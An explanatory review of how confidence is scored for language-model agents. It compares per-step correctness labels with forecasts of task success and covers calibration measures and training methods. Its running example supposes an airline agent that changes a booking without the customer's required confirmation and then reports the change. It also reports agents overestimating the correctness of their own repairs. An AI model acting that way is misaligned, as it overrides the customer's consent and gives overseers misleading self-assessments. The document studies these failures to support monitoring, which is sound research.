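# Step-level correctness and end-task success as targets for agent confidence

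## Agents, confidence and how confidence is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, pursues a goal by acting, looking at the result and acting again. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is anything the model can operate by writing text, such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a loop in which the agent gets information from its environment after each action and stops when the task is complete or it reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of turns.

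Agents make mistakes, and some are expensive or irreversible. Developers would therefore like a number beside each action that shows how far to trust the agent at that point. They can check this number against whether the action was right or whether the whole task succeeded. The same number can do well on one check and badly on the other.

### A flight change, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to a nonstop on Saturday morning. The agent asks for the booking reference, and the customer supplies it. The agent looks up the reservation, searches for nonstop Saturday flights, offers the earliest of the three it finds, and makes the change once the customer agrees.

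A *step* is one turn of the agent, consisting of an action, such as a tool call, a search or a message, and any reasoning the model writes before it. This example has five steps. The replies from the customer and the database are *observations*. The *run*, also called a trajectory or episode, is the full sequence of steps and observations, and the *history* at a given step is everything in the run up to that point. The history does not contain every fact about the situation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a flight-booking agent as its example, separates the log of the interaction, which the agent can read in full, from the state of the company's database, which the agent can see only through tool calls.

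The *outcome*, Y, is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A *step label*, Y_t, is 1 if step t was correct and 0 if it was wrong, though deciding what counts as a correct step is harder than it looks.

Six test environments recur in the research on agent confidence:

- ALFWorld: simulated household tasks in text, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020).
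- WebShop: a simulated shopping site, from *WebShop* (2022), where the agent must buy a product that matches a written instruction.
- HotpotQA: 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, designed so that answering takes more than one document.
- GSM8K: 8,500 grade-school math word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*.
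- CoQA: conversations about a passage of text, from Reddy and Chen (2018), in *CoQA*, in which later questions often depend on earlier questions and answers.
- τ²-bench: customer service in retail, airline and telecom settings with a simulated customer, by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*.

τ²-bench shows how a test can settle the outcome without anyone's opinion. In its telecom tasks, a program inspects the final state of the simulated phone and account, and the run succeeds only if, for instance, the customer's service is connected. GSM8K and CoQA began as plain question sets. Researchers turn them into multi-step tasks by treating each intermediate calculation, or each answer in the conversation, as a step.

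### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a confidence is to ask the model for one. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, prompts the agent to write an action on one line and, on the next, an integer from 0 to 100 for its chance of completing the task. Researchers can also use the probability the model assigns to its own words. They can show it a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read off the probability of the word "True". Another method is to run the model repeatedly and measure agreement. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives the example of drawing 20 answers to one question and taking the share that match. Researchers can also train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The classifiers in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*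 (2026) predict success from activations recorded before the model begins its answer.

All four methods have drawbacks that get worse with agents. Word probabilities require no extra computation, but as Oh and colleagues note, most leading models do not consistently provide them. Classifiers need access to the model's internals, which few companies give. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every step in a long run, and agreement between actions is hard to define. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while the same call made twice may return different results because the environment has changed. Asking the model for its confidence works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but no theory guarantees that the number means anything, and models tend to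 give high, round numbers.

### One number, two questions

Suppose the airline's agent assigns 0.9 to its search for Saturday flights. The 0.9 could be a *step confidence*, an estimate of the probability that the action is right (Y_t = 1). It could also be a *task forecast*, an estimate of the probability that the task will succeed (Y = 1) given the history so far.

Suppose the airline collects a thousand logged runs that reached this point with the same confidence of 0.9. Searching was the right step in 900 runs, but the customer ended up on a suitable flight in only 400. In the other 600, seats had sold out, the fare did not allow changes, or the agent made a mistake later. The 0.9 is therefore exactly right as a step confidence but far too high as a forecast of task success.

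Gaps of this size occur in real data. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, trained a small Llama model on CoQA, where conversations average 13.5 questions. It got 81.2% of individual answers right but only 16.1% of whole conversations. A constant confidence of 0.9 would be about 9 percentage points too high for the steps and 74 points too high for the conversations. On GSM8K, accuracy was lower for steps (47.6%) than for final answers (65.6%), so a confidence of 0.9 would be further off for the steps. GPT-5 assigned the labels for both datasets, and a manual check of 100 samples from each found them more than 96% accurate.

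### Calibration, error and ranking

Judging whether 0.9 was a good probability requires a collection of predictions, each with a confidence c and a 0-or-1 result, rather than a single event. The measures below can score both step confidences, using the step labels Y_t as the results, and task forecasts, using the outcome Y.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If predictions are perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of those made at 0.9 come true, and in general Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups predictions by similar confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate across the groups, weighted by group size. Ten equal-width bins are a common choice of groups. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.

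ECE doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident. The *signed gap* is mean confidence minus observed success rate, so it is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. However, opposite errors cancel. An agent whose confidence is 0.2 too low early in its runs and 0.2 too high late in them can have an overall signed gap of zero, so it makes sense to compute the gap separately for early and late steps.

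The *Brier score* is the mean of (c − Y)², the squared difference between confidence and result, and lower is better. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, each at confidence 0.9, and seven are correct. All ten fall in one group, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the signed gap is +0.2. Each correct action adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The sum is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.5, so the Brier score is 2.5/10 = 0.25.

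That 0.25 is the sum of two parts. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no choice of c can reduce it. The second, 0.2² = 0.04, is the penalty for forecasting 0.9 when the true probability was 0.7. This penalty is zero only when c = p, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the property is why Hathidara can use the Brier score as a training reward.

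*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every success outranks every failure, and 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

Four ways of assigning confidence to the same ten actions show how far these measures can diverge:

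| Confidence assigned | Signed gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all ten | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 to five (all correct), 0.4 to five (two correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 to the seven correct, 0.85 to the three wrong | +0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The constant forecast of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which action to check, because all ten actions get the same score. The forecast in the third row is just as well calibrated, and all three errors fall in the lower-scored half of the actions. The forecast in the last row is badly overconfident, but a developer who knew to stop any action scored below 0.9 would catch every error.

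Lin and colleagues had a Llama-3.1-8B agent state its chance of success at every step of 416 ALFWorld runs. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so they tended to be higher in runs that failed. The researchers then recalibrated them with isotonic regression, which replaces each forecast with an observed success rate but cannot reverse the order of any two forecasts. Because the original order was mostly wrong, the best fit was close to the constant forecast, at about 0.11, the share of all steps that belonged to successful runs. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. A simple model that used only the number of steps taken had a slightly worse ECE, 0.009, and an AUROC of 0.768. The recalibrated forecasts would therefore rank higher in a comparison based only on calibration, even though they did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

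Before any correction, stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and poor at ranking correct work above incorrect work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 software-repair tasks, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed each finished repair and estimated the probability that it was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the success rate was 22%, a signed gap of +0.55. The gap was +0.38 for GPT-5.2-Codex and +0.34 for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for all three, so the reviewers could barely tell correct repairs from incorrect ones. Fitting a simple rising correction curve to the GPT model's estimates reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but this doesn't improve the ranking, because a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order.

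Other agents show similar weaknesses. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks under all three prompting methods, with ECE from 0.24 to 0.66. On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues averaged stated confidence over the steps of each run and measured AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5.

A high AUROC also needs checking, because it depends on which successes and failures are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. If every run of the easier task gets a confidence of 0.9 and every run of the harder one gets 0.1, without anyone looking at the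 runs, the AUROC is 0.90. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easier task and the failure from the harder one, so the ranking is right. In 18, both runs come from the same task and tie, and each tie counts as half. The ranking is wrong in the remaining pair. Within either task, the AUROC is exactly 0.50. These confidences could help a developer decide which task to give the agent, but not whether to interrupt a run that has already begun.

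## What makes a single step correct

Scoring a step confidence requires a step label, and a step label requires a rule for what counts as correct. Researchers use several rules, which can give different answers for the same step. A worse version of the flight change shows where they differ. The customer again wants to move a Friday flight to a nonstop on Saturday morning, and this time includes the booking reference in the first message. The airline requires its agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before changing a booking, and the fare allows only one change. The run has five steps:

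1. The agent looks up the reservation.
2. It searches for nonstop flights on Sunday, the wrong day.
3. It notices the mistake and searches for nonstop flights on Saturday.
4. It moves the booking to the earliest Saturday flight without asking the customer.
5. It tells the customer that the change is complete.

The airline treats an unconfirmed change as a failure, so Y = 0. Steps 2 and 4 look wrong, but the Sunday search in step 2 did no harm, while the unconfirmed change in step 4 is irreversible. Step 5 accurately reports a change that the agent should not have made.

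### Labels judged locally

Under the most lenient rule, a step is correct if it is a *valid action*, one the environment can carry out in its current state. A search with a nonexistent airport code would get 0. All five steps here get 1, and step 4 is included because the booking system accepts the change.

A *local-goal* label is 1 if the step achieves its immediate purpose within the task. Step 2 gets 0 because it was meant to find Saturday flights and didn't. Step 4 is harder to label. It gets 1 if its purpose was to put the customer on a nonstop Saturday flight, but 0 if its purpose was to do so with the customer's agreement. Someone has to write down the purpose of each step, and the label can depend on the wording. The table below uses the narrower purpose for step 4.

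Two other labels use a count instead of the wording. ALFWorld, the simulated household, comes with an expert planner that can work out the remaining actions from any state. Lin and colleagues use the number of remaining actions as the distance to the goal. Their *non-regressive* label is 1 if a step does not increase that distance. Their *strict-progress* label is more demanding, and in the table it is taken to be 1 only if the distance falls.

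At the start of the flight change, the shortest plan has four actions: look up the booking, search Saturday, ask the customer and make the change. Step 1 reduces the distance to three. Step 2, the Sunday search, leaves it at three, so it is non-regressive but makes no strict progress. Step 3 reduces the distance to two. Step 4 makes success impossible and the distance infinite, so it fails on both labels. Step 5 leaves the distance infinite, so it is non-regressive, as is anything else the agent does once success is impossible. The non-regressive label can be very lenient in practice. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with Llama-3.1-8B, 96% of steps were non-regressive, but the agent completed only 31.7% of its tasks.

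A step can also be valid but achieve almost nothing, so in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), a language-model judge rates each step of a mathematical solution for both validity and progress before giving it a final label. A step that mostly repeats earlier work, for example, can be fully valid but make only "minimal" progress.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a tool-using agent +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Reasonable steps that make little difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be down, get 0. This label is meant to avoid penalising agents for the trial and error they need in an unfamiliar environment. Searching Sunday as well as Saturday to give the customer more options could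 get 0, but searching Sunday because the agent misread the request is a factual error and gets −1.

Under this scheme, finding and correcting an earlier error earns +1, so step 3 gets full credit. Violating a policy earns −1, so step 4 is wrong even though the booking system accepted it. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task, so step 5 gets −1 too.

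### Labels that depend on the outcome

A *survival label* is 1 if success is still possible after the step, and 0 otherwise. Steps 1, 2 and 3 get 1, because the agent could still have asked for confirmation and then changed the booking. Steps 4 and 5 get 0. The label doesn't measure how likely success is, so a step that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 1% still gets 1.

The *rollout value* captures that difference. Researchers restart the agent many times from the same point and record the share of continuations that succeed. Suppose that ten continuations after step 1 produce six successes, ten after step 2 produce five, and ten after step 3 produce seven. The value after step 1 is only 0.6, even though looking up the reservation was correct, because the agent tends to forget the confirmation later. The same step would have a higher value if the agent never forgot.

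*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) criticises rollout labels because a step's score reflects what comes after it, which makes the actual error hard to locate. The score also depends on which model continues the run and how researchers sample the continuations. A small number of rollouts is also a poor test of whether a run can still succeed. If the true chance of success is 10%, ten continuations will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a recoverable position can easily look hopeless.

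*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the *decisive error* of a failed run as the earliest wrong step where correcting the action and letting the run continue from there would have led to success. This definition is meant to separate the cause of a failure from mistakes that the agent later corrected, such as step 2, and from later symptoms, such as step 5.

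The thought experiment doesn't specify what the agent does after the corrected step, and an agent can behave differently each time it runs. If its later steps stay the same, correcting step 2 still leaves the unconfirmed change in place, so step 4 is the decisive error. If the agent instead generates its later steps anew, it is in much the same position as after step 3, where seven in ten continuations succeeded, so step 2 would often count as decisive. Liao and colleagues ask a language model whether a minimal repair of the step would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the task. This matches the expert judgements in Who&When, the benchmark they use.

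### The first-error convention

Much of the work on mathematical reasoning labels only the first mistake. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), the label for a solution is the position of its first wrong step. Steps before it count as correct, and later steps are not judged, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for a calculation that starts from a false result. Jia and colleagues instead label each *prefix*, the solution up to and including a given step. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so every prefix from the first mistake onward is wrong.

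This convention makes sense for a proof, where one false line undermines everything built on it, but it suits agents less well. In the flight example, the first error is the harmless Sunday search. One version of the convention then leaves the unconfirmed change unjudged, and the other gives it the same label as the successful correction in step 3. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis, though they argue that a simple transformation extends their method to reasoning that backtracks.

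The table gives every step its label under each convention, using the invented rollout counts from above and assuming that the agent's later behaviour stays fixed for the decisive error:

| Convention | 1. Look up booking | 2. Search Sunday | 3. Search Saturday | 4. Change without asking | 5. Report the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local goal met | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
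| Non-regressive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict progress | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| First error, later steps unjudged | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| First error, later steps wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rollout value | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive error | no | no | no | yes | no |

A confidence of 0.9 on step 4 would be reasonable if the target were whether the action is valid, but badly wrong if the target were survival.

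The choice of convention also changes the share of steps counted as correct on real runs. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) estimates the probability that an agent's next action will advance its task. One test used 232 tasks on live websites, and each task had a list of pages, elements or values that the agent had to reach. When only the steps that reached one of these points counted as correct, 13.7% of steps were correct. Counting every step up to the last point reached raised the share to between 26% and 30%, depending on the model. With a language-model judge that also accepted harmless exploration and alternative routes, the share was between 59% and 70%.

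On these tasks, GPT-5.4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.528 under the second rule and 0.188 under the judge's labels, although the confidences themselves were the same. The researchers' own method was far better calibrated than stated confidence under the second rule, with an ECE of 0.171, but slightly worse under the judge's labels, at 0.199.

Lin and colleagues also found that the correlation between a step's correctness and an error-free run up to that point depended on the label. In the same Qwen3.5-9B runs on ALFWorld, it was 0.035 for the non-regressive label, 0.178 for valid actions and 0.395 for strict progress. The first figure alone would suggest that steps are almost independent.

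### Labels available now and labels that add up

Lin and colleagues describe the choice of convention as a trade-off between local observability and composability. A label is locally observable if someone can assign it as soon as the step is over. Labels are composable if multiplying them across a run of T steps gives the outcome, Y = Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Y_T.

Multiplying the local labels of a task's steps does not generally give the label for the whole task. All five steps of the flight change were valid actions, so the product of their validity labels is 1, but the task failed. If the agent had asked for confirmation after step 3 and then changed the booking, the task would have succeeded, but the product of the local-goal labels would still have been 0 because of the Sunday search. A step can also achieve its local goal and ruin the task, for example if the agent cancels the Friday seat before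 finding out that Saturday is full.

Survival labels always compose, meaning that their product matches the task's outcome. If the task succeeds, success was still possible after every step, so every label is 1. If it fails, success is no longer possible after the last step, so the last label is 0 and so is the product. But an observer usually can't tell during a run whether success is still possible. Lin and colleagues point out that estimating this brings back the problem of forecasting the task's success, which step labels were supposed to make easier.

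The trade-off is less severe where someone has a complete model of the environment. In ALFWorld, the expert planner could in principle check after each step whether the remaining plan still fits the 50-step limit, which would give a survival label immediately. An airline has no such planner, because customers may change their minds and other people may buy the seats.

Some labels fall between the two extremes because they use the rest of the run but not a verdict on whether the task succeeded. In *DENSE* (2026), a language model reads a complete run and labels all its actions together, without access to the external check of the result. The model is instructed to consider later events, so an action that looked reasonable may lose credit if the agent later undid it or made it redundant. Zeng and colleagues also label steps in hindsight, with instructions to treat a step as unproductive if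 the agent had to retry it or change its approach. The Sunday search would probably count as unproductive under both schemes, but nobody could assign that label until step 3 revealed the mistake. Such labels can help train or inform a monitor for future runs, but they arrive too late to guide the step they describe.

### The objection from many valid actions

Hathidara argues that step correctness is the wrong target and that only the final outcome matters as a label. Long tasks have many valid solutions, so several actions may be correct at each step, which Hathidara says makes local correctness "ill-defined".

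A common way to label steps is to compare each action with a single reference solution, and the objection is strong against this method. It would mark an agent wrong for offering the customer all three Saturday flights if the reference offered only the earliest. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism, that matching a single path penalises legitimate exploration.

Zeng and colleagues labelled steps by comparing them with a reference, then had the more permissive judge label them again. The judge accepted about 23% of the GPT-5.4 steps that the reference had marked wrong on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, and about 60% on AMEX, which covers tasks on mobile phones. Some of the accepted steps were harmless detours rather than equally good routes, and the researchers note that the comparison does not show which set of labels is better. Even so, a reference that rejects this many defensible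 steps could make a well-calibrated agent look badly overconfident.

Correctness is still well-defined when there are several right answers, because a step can count as correct if it belongs to a set of acceptable actions. The distance labels already work this way, since any action that keeps the agent equally close to the goal is non-regressive. *AgentLens* (2026) builds such a set for coding agents by merging several successful runs of a task into one graph, in which each path from start to finish is a known solution. Two different search commands with the same purpose can occupy the same point in the graph. The graph used to evaluate a run excludes that run, so its steps don't count as correct just because the run took them.

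Even a single reference can be useful if researchers update it as the run goes on. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tests a model that picks each action from a list of legal options. The test environments compute a new reference action for each state the model reaches, including states that follow a mistake. The search for Saturday flights in step 3 would count as correct despite the error before it. Where several actions are equally good, agreement with the reference gives a lower bound on the quality of the steps.

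People can also often agree on step labels. In AgentProcessBench, two experts independently labelled each run and gave 89.1% of steps the same label, though they could consult official solutions and model-written labels. Some actions are wrong whichever route the agent takes. For example, changing a flight without the required confirmation is an error, even if no one has listed all the good ways to change a flight.

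When several actions are acceptable, treating the probability of the chosen action as the step confidence can make an agent look underconfident. Suppose an agent is equally likely to offer the customer one flight, two flights or three, and all three choices are acceptable. The action it picks has a probability of only 1/3, even though it is certain to be correct. Measures of how widely an agent's probability is spread over possible actions have a related problem. Lin and colleagues point out that a wide spread may reflect harmless variety among equally valid choices.

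One limit of the reply to Hathidara is that a set built from earlier runs contains only the routes those runs took, so it may miss a new and better solution. The set must also account for the steps remaining. Repeating the Saturday search once is harmless, but an agent that repeats it until it reaches the step limit will fail, even though no repeat moves it further from the goal.

More seriously, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happens next. Suppose the agent could cancel the Friday flight and make a new booking instead of changing the old one. This may be sensible if seats are plentiful and the agent reliably completes the new booking, but it is a terrible plan otherwise. To decide whether the cancellation belongs in the set of acceptable actions, someone has to estimate the chance of success after it, which is what the rollout value measures, so a label that was supposed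 to be local now depends on the outcome.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on the task. Step correctness is a usable target when explicit rules, a planner or a good collection of solutions can identify the acceptable actions. Hathidara's case for using the outcome is much stronger in open-ended research or programming, where often only later success shows whether an approach was promising or a dead end.

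### Process reward models come in both kinds

*Process reward models* score the individual steps of a solution or a run, but these scores do not always express confidence that a step is correct. Gadetsky and colleagues train theirs to estimate whether each step is correct, but they note that other researchers use the term for a model that estimates the probability that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method for labelling mathematical solutions automatically, takes the second approach, labelling each step by its potential to lead to a correct final answer.

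The source of the training data doesn't determine what counts as a correct step either. Jia and colleagues train on Math-Shepherd's solutions but discard its step labels and keep only whether each final answer was correct. Their model is still meant to find the first wrong step, and its training relies on the assumption that a solution is correct if and only if all its steps are.

The difference would matter to anyone using such a model to monitor the airline's agent. After the reservation lookup in step 1, an accurate model of step correctness would give a score close to 1, while an accurate model of eventual success would give about 0.6. A developer who mistook the second score for the first would look for an error in the lookup, when the risk was that the agent would later fail to ask the customer.

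## Final task success as the thing to predict

A score of 0.6 after the reservation lookup is a task forecast. It estimates P(Y = 1 | h_t), the probability that the task will succeed given h_t, the history up to step t. Hathidara trains agents to state this probability at every step, and *VLAConf* (2026) uses the same target for robots that follow written instructions.

A rollout value estimates this probability from many continuations, but researchers usually have only the one that happened, so they label every step with its outcome. In the failed flight change, all five steps get 0, including the correct lookup in step 1. If the agent had asked the customer before changing the booking, all five would have got 1, including the search for the wrong day.

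These labels would make no sense as judgements of the steps, but they work for training a forecast. If 400 of 1,000 runs with the same history succeed, that history appears 400 times with label 1 and 600 times with label 0. The forecast with the lowest average Brier score is then 0.4, the true probability. An inherited label is a rollout value based on a single continuation, so it is right on average but very noisy.

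Inheritance also turns a few outcomes into many labels. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small monitor to stop coding runs that are likely to fail. They cut runs on 4,867 tasks into 61,315 short windows, each showing the agent's three most recent actions and their results. They labeled every window from a failed run ABORT, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains two predictors, one for success and one for failure, on partial runs with inherited labels. If neither gives a high probability, the run continues.

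The 61,315 windows contain much less information than the same number of independent windows would, because all the windows from one run share an outcome. Long runs also count for more than short ones. In Hathidara's ALFWorld tests, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its runs, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs. A forecast averaged over all steps should therefore come close to 5.7%, which can look far too pessimistic to someone who knows only the 20.1% success rate.

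### What the agent was asked

Suppose the airline's agent states a confidence of 0.95 in the reservation lookup. The lookup is correct, so the Brier penalty against the step label is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If the run later fails, the penalty for the same confidence against the final outcome is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as large.

If the agent was asked only whether the lookup was the right action, 0.95 was a good answer and the large penalty doesn't reflect its judgement. If it was asked about the whole task, the penalty may reflect a bad forecast, but one failure isn't enough to show that. If the true chance of success is 0.6, a forecast of 0.95 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. Even a perfect forecast of 0.6 would have an expected penalty of 0.24, because the task's outcome is uncertain. The error in the forecast adds 0.35² = 0.1225.

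The wording of the prompt therefore affects what a confidence score measures. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of research questions that can take dozens of web searches. Their main prompt asked how likely the current search or page visit was to retrieve relevant information, but they scored the stated confidence against whether the final answer was correct. Halfway through the runs, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. They call this substantial overconfidence, but an agent that gives its next search a 77% chance of finding something useful has not predicted whether its final answer will be correct.

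Other studies measure confidence that the whole task will succeed. Hathidara asks the agent for its confidence that "THIS EPISODE will ultimately succeed". Kaddour and colleagues found that models were overconfident about their software repairs both after finishing them and before starting, and the overconfidence before starting is a real error in forecasting task success.

### The argument for using only the outcome

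Several actions may well be correct at the same step, but a step label can accept all of them. Hathidara is therefore wrong to infer that step correctness is ill-defined when a task has many valid solutions, and wrong to conclude from this that only the outcome can serve as a label.

Even if step correctness were ill-defined, developers could use labels other than the outcome. A survival label doesn't require anyone to say which action was best. Developers could also label each step by whether it broke an explicit rule, exposed private data or spent money.

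A task can also have several valid outcomes, such as different acceptable answers to a question or different working fixes for a software bug. A grader that accepts only one exact string would mark "NYC" wrong if the reference answer were "New York City". Software test suites avoid this problem by accepting any fix that passes. Having several valid answers therefore doesn't make step labels meaningless, because it would make many outcome labels meaningless too.

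Hathidara also gives an independent, practical reason for predicting final success. Someone deciding whether to let an agent continue, check its work or hand the task to a person needs to know whether the current attempt is likely to succeed. That makes the outcome a useful target, though it doesn't make step labels meaningless. Benchmarks also usually record the outcome of every run.

### Training an agent to forecast its own success

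Hathidara tested the idea with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, WebShop and the text adventure games of TextWorld. The reward for the confidence c stated at each step is 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is the outcome of the whole run. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so the model gets the highest reward on average by stating the true probability of success.

The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the offline experiments, the model learned from recordings of runs it had made before training, one per game. Hathidara cut these into partial histories and had the model produce eight responses to each. The main reward gave a weight of 0.5 to reproducing the recorded action, 0.2 to the correct format and 0.3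 to the confidence. Rewarding only the recorded action is somewhat at odds with the claim that many actions are valid, though the confidence was still trained on the outcome.

AUROC on held-out recordings rose in all three environments. The table also compares the success rate among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence with the average over all steps:

| Environment | AUROC before | AUROC after | Success in top 10%, before | Success in top 10%, after |
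|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 1.55 × average | 4.33 × average |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 1.57 × average | 4.35 × average |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 1.11 × average | 4.35 × average |

The WebShop figures are uncertain because they rest on only about 20 steps with a successful outcome. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached 0.787 on ALFWorld, 0.855 on TextWorld and 0.799 on WebShop. Much of the trained signal may therefore reflect how far the run had gone.

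The exact reward formula mattered little. Six ways of rewarding confidence produced AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 on WebShop, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Without any reward for confidence, the AUROC was 0.559.

Hathidara then trained agents online in ALFWorld, on runs the agents generated themselves. Each of the four versions of the reward combined the Brier score with a small bonus for confidences that were away from 0 and 1 or spread out within a group. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The share of tasks completed hardly changed.

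Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Mean confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 4.6% to 5.7% of all steps, depending on the agent, belonged to successful runs. An agent that always gave this share as its confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between about 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. The first three steps give better evidence that the agents learned more than the rarity of success. On those steps, three of the four trained agents had Brier scores between 0.137 and 0.140, while a constant forecast would score between 0.15 and 0.16. AUROC on the same steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

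The agents mostly learned which tasks they were likely to fail. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, using the 15 to 20 tasks where an agent had both. The untrained agent's AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606, and the trained agents scored between 0.585 and 0.661. None of the trained agents met the improvement criterion Hathidara had set in advance.

On TextWorld, this AUROC for attempts at the same task did improve, by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara could not tell whether the early gain came from the confidence reward or from the trained agent stating a confidence more often.

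Part of this weakness comes from the target itself. Before the first action, every attempt at a task has the same history, so P(Y = 1 | h) is the same for all of them. Even a perfect forecaster would have a within-task AUROC of 0.5 at that point. It can tell attempts apart only after the agent has begun to act.

The same pattern appears in larger collections of runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of the comparisons in a typical AUROC involve runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor using only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall, but 0.500 among attempts by one model at one task. On this stricter test, monitors based on the agent's actions or activations scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, though they did better later in the run and with weaker agents.

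A good forecast may not require running the agent. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) presents a method that predicts success from features of the coding task and the agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the method reached an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out tasks, and 0.786 when it used only the written problem statement.

### Forecasts made when the answer is ready

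Hathidara contrasts this approach with three methods that train confidence on the correctness of the current answer or step. All three train on whether the final answer is right, not on labels for individual steps. In a question-answering task, that correctness is the outcome, so their target is also P(Y = 1 | h), but only at the end, when the history already contains the answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these methods, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives one answer and one confidence q, and the reward is R − (q − R)², where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states q = p for an answer with probability p of being right, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't guarantee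 this, because a 50–50 answer stated with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

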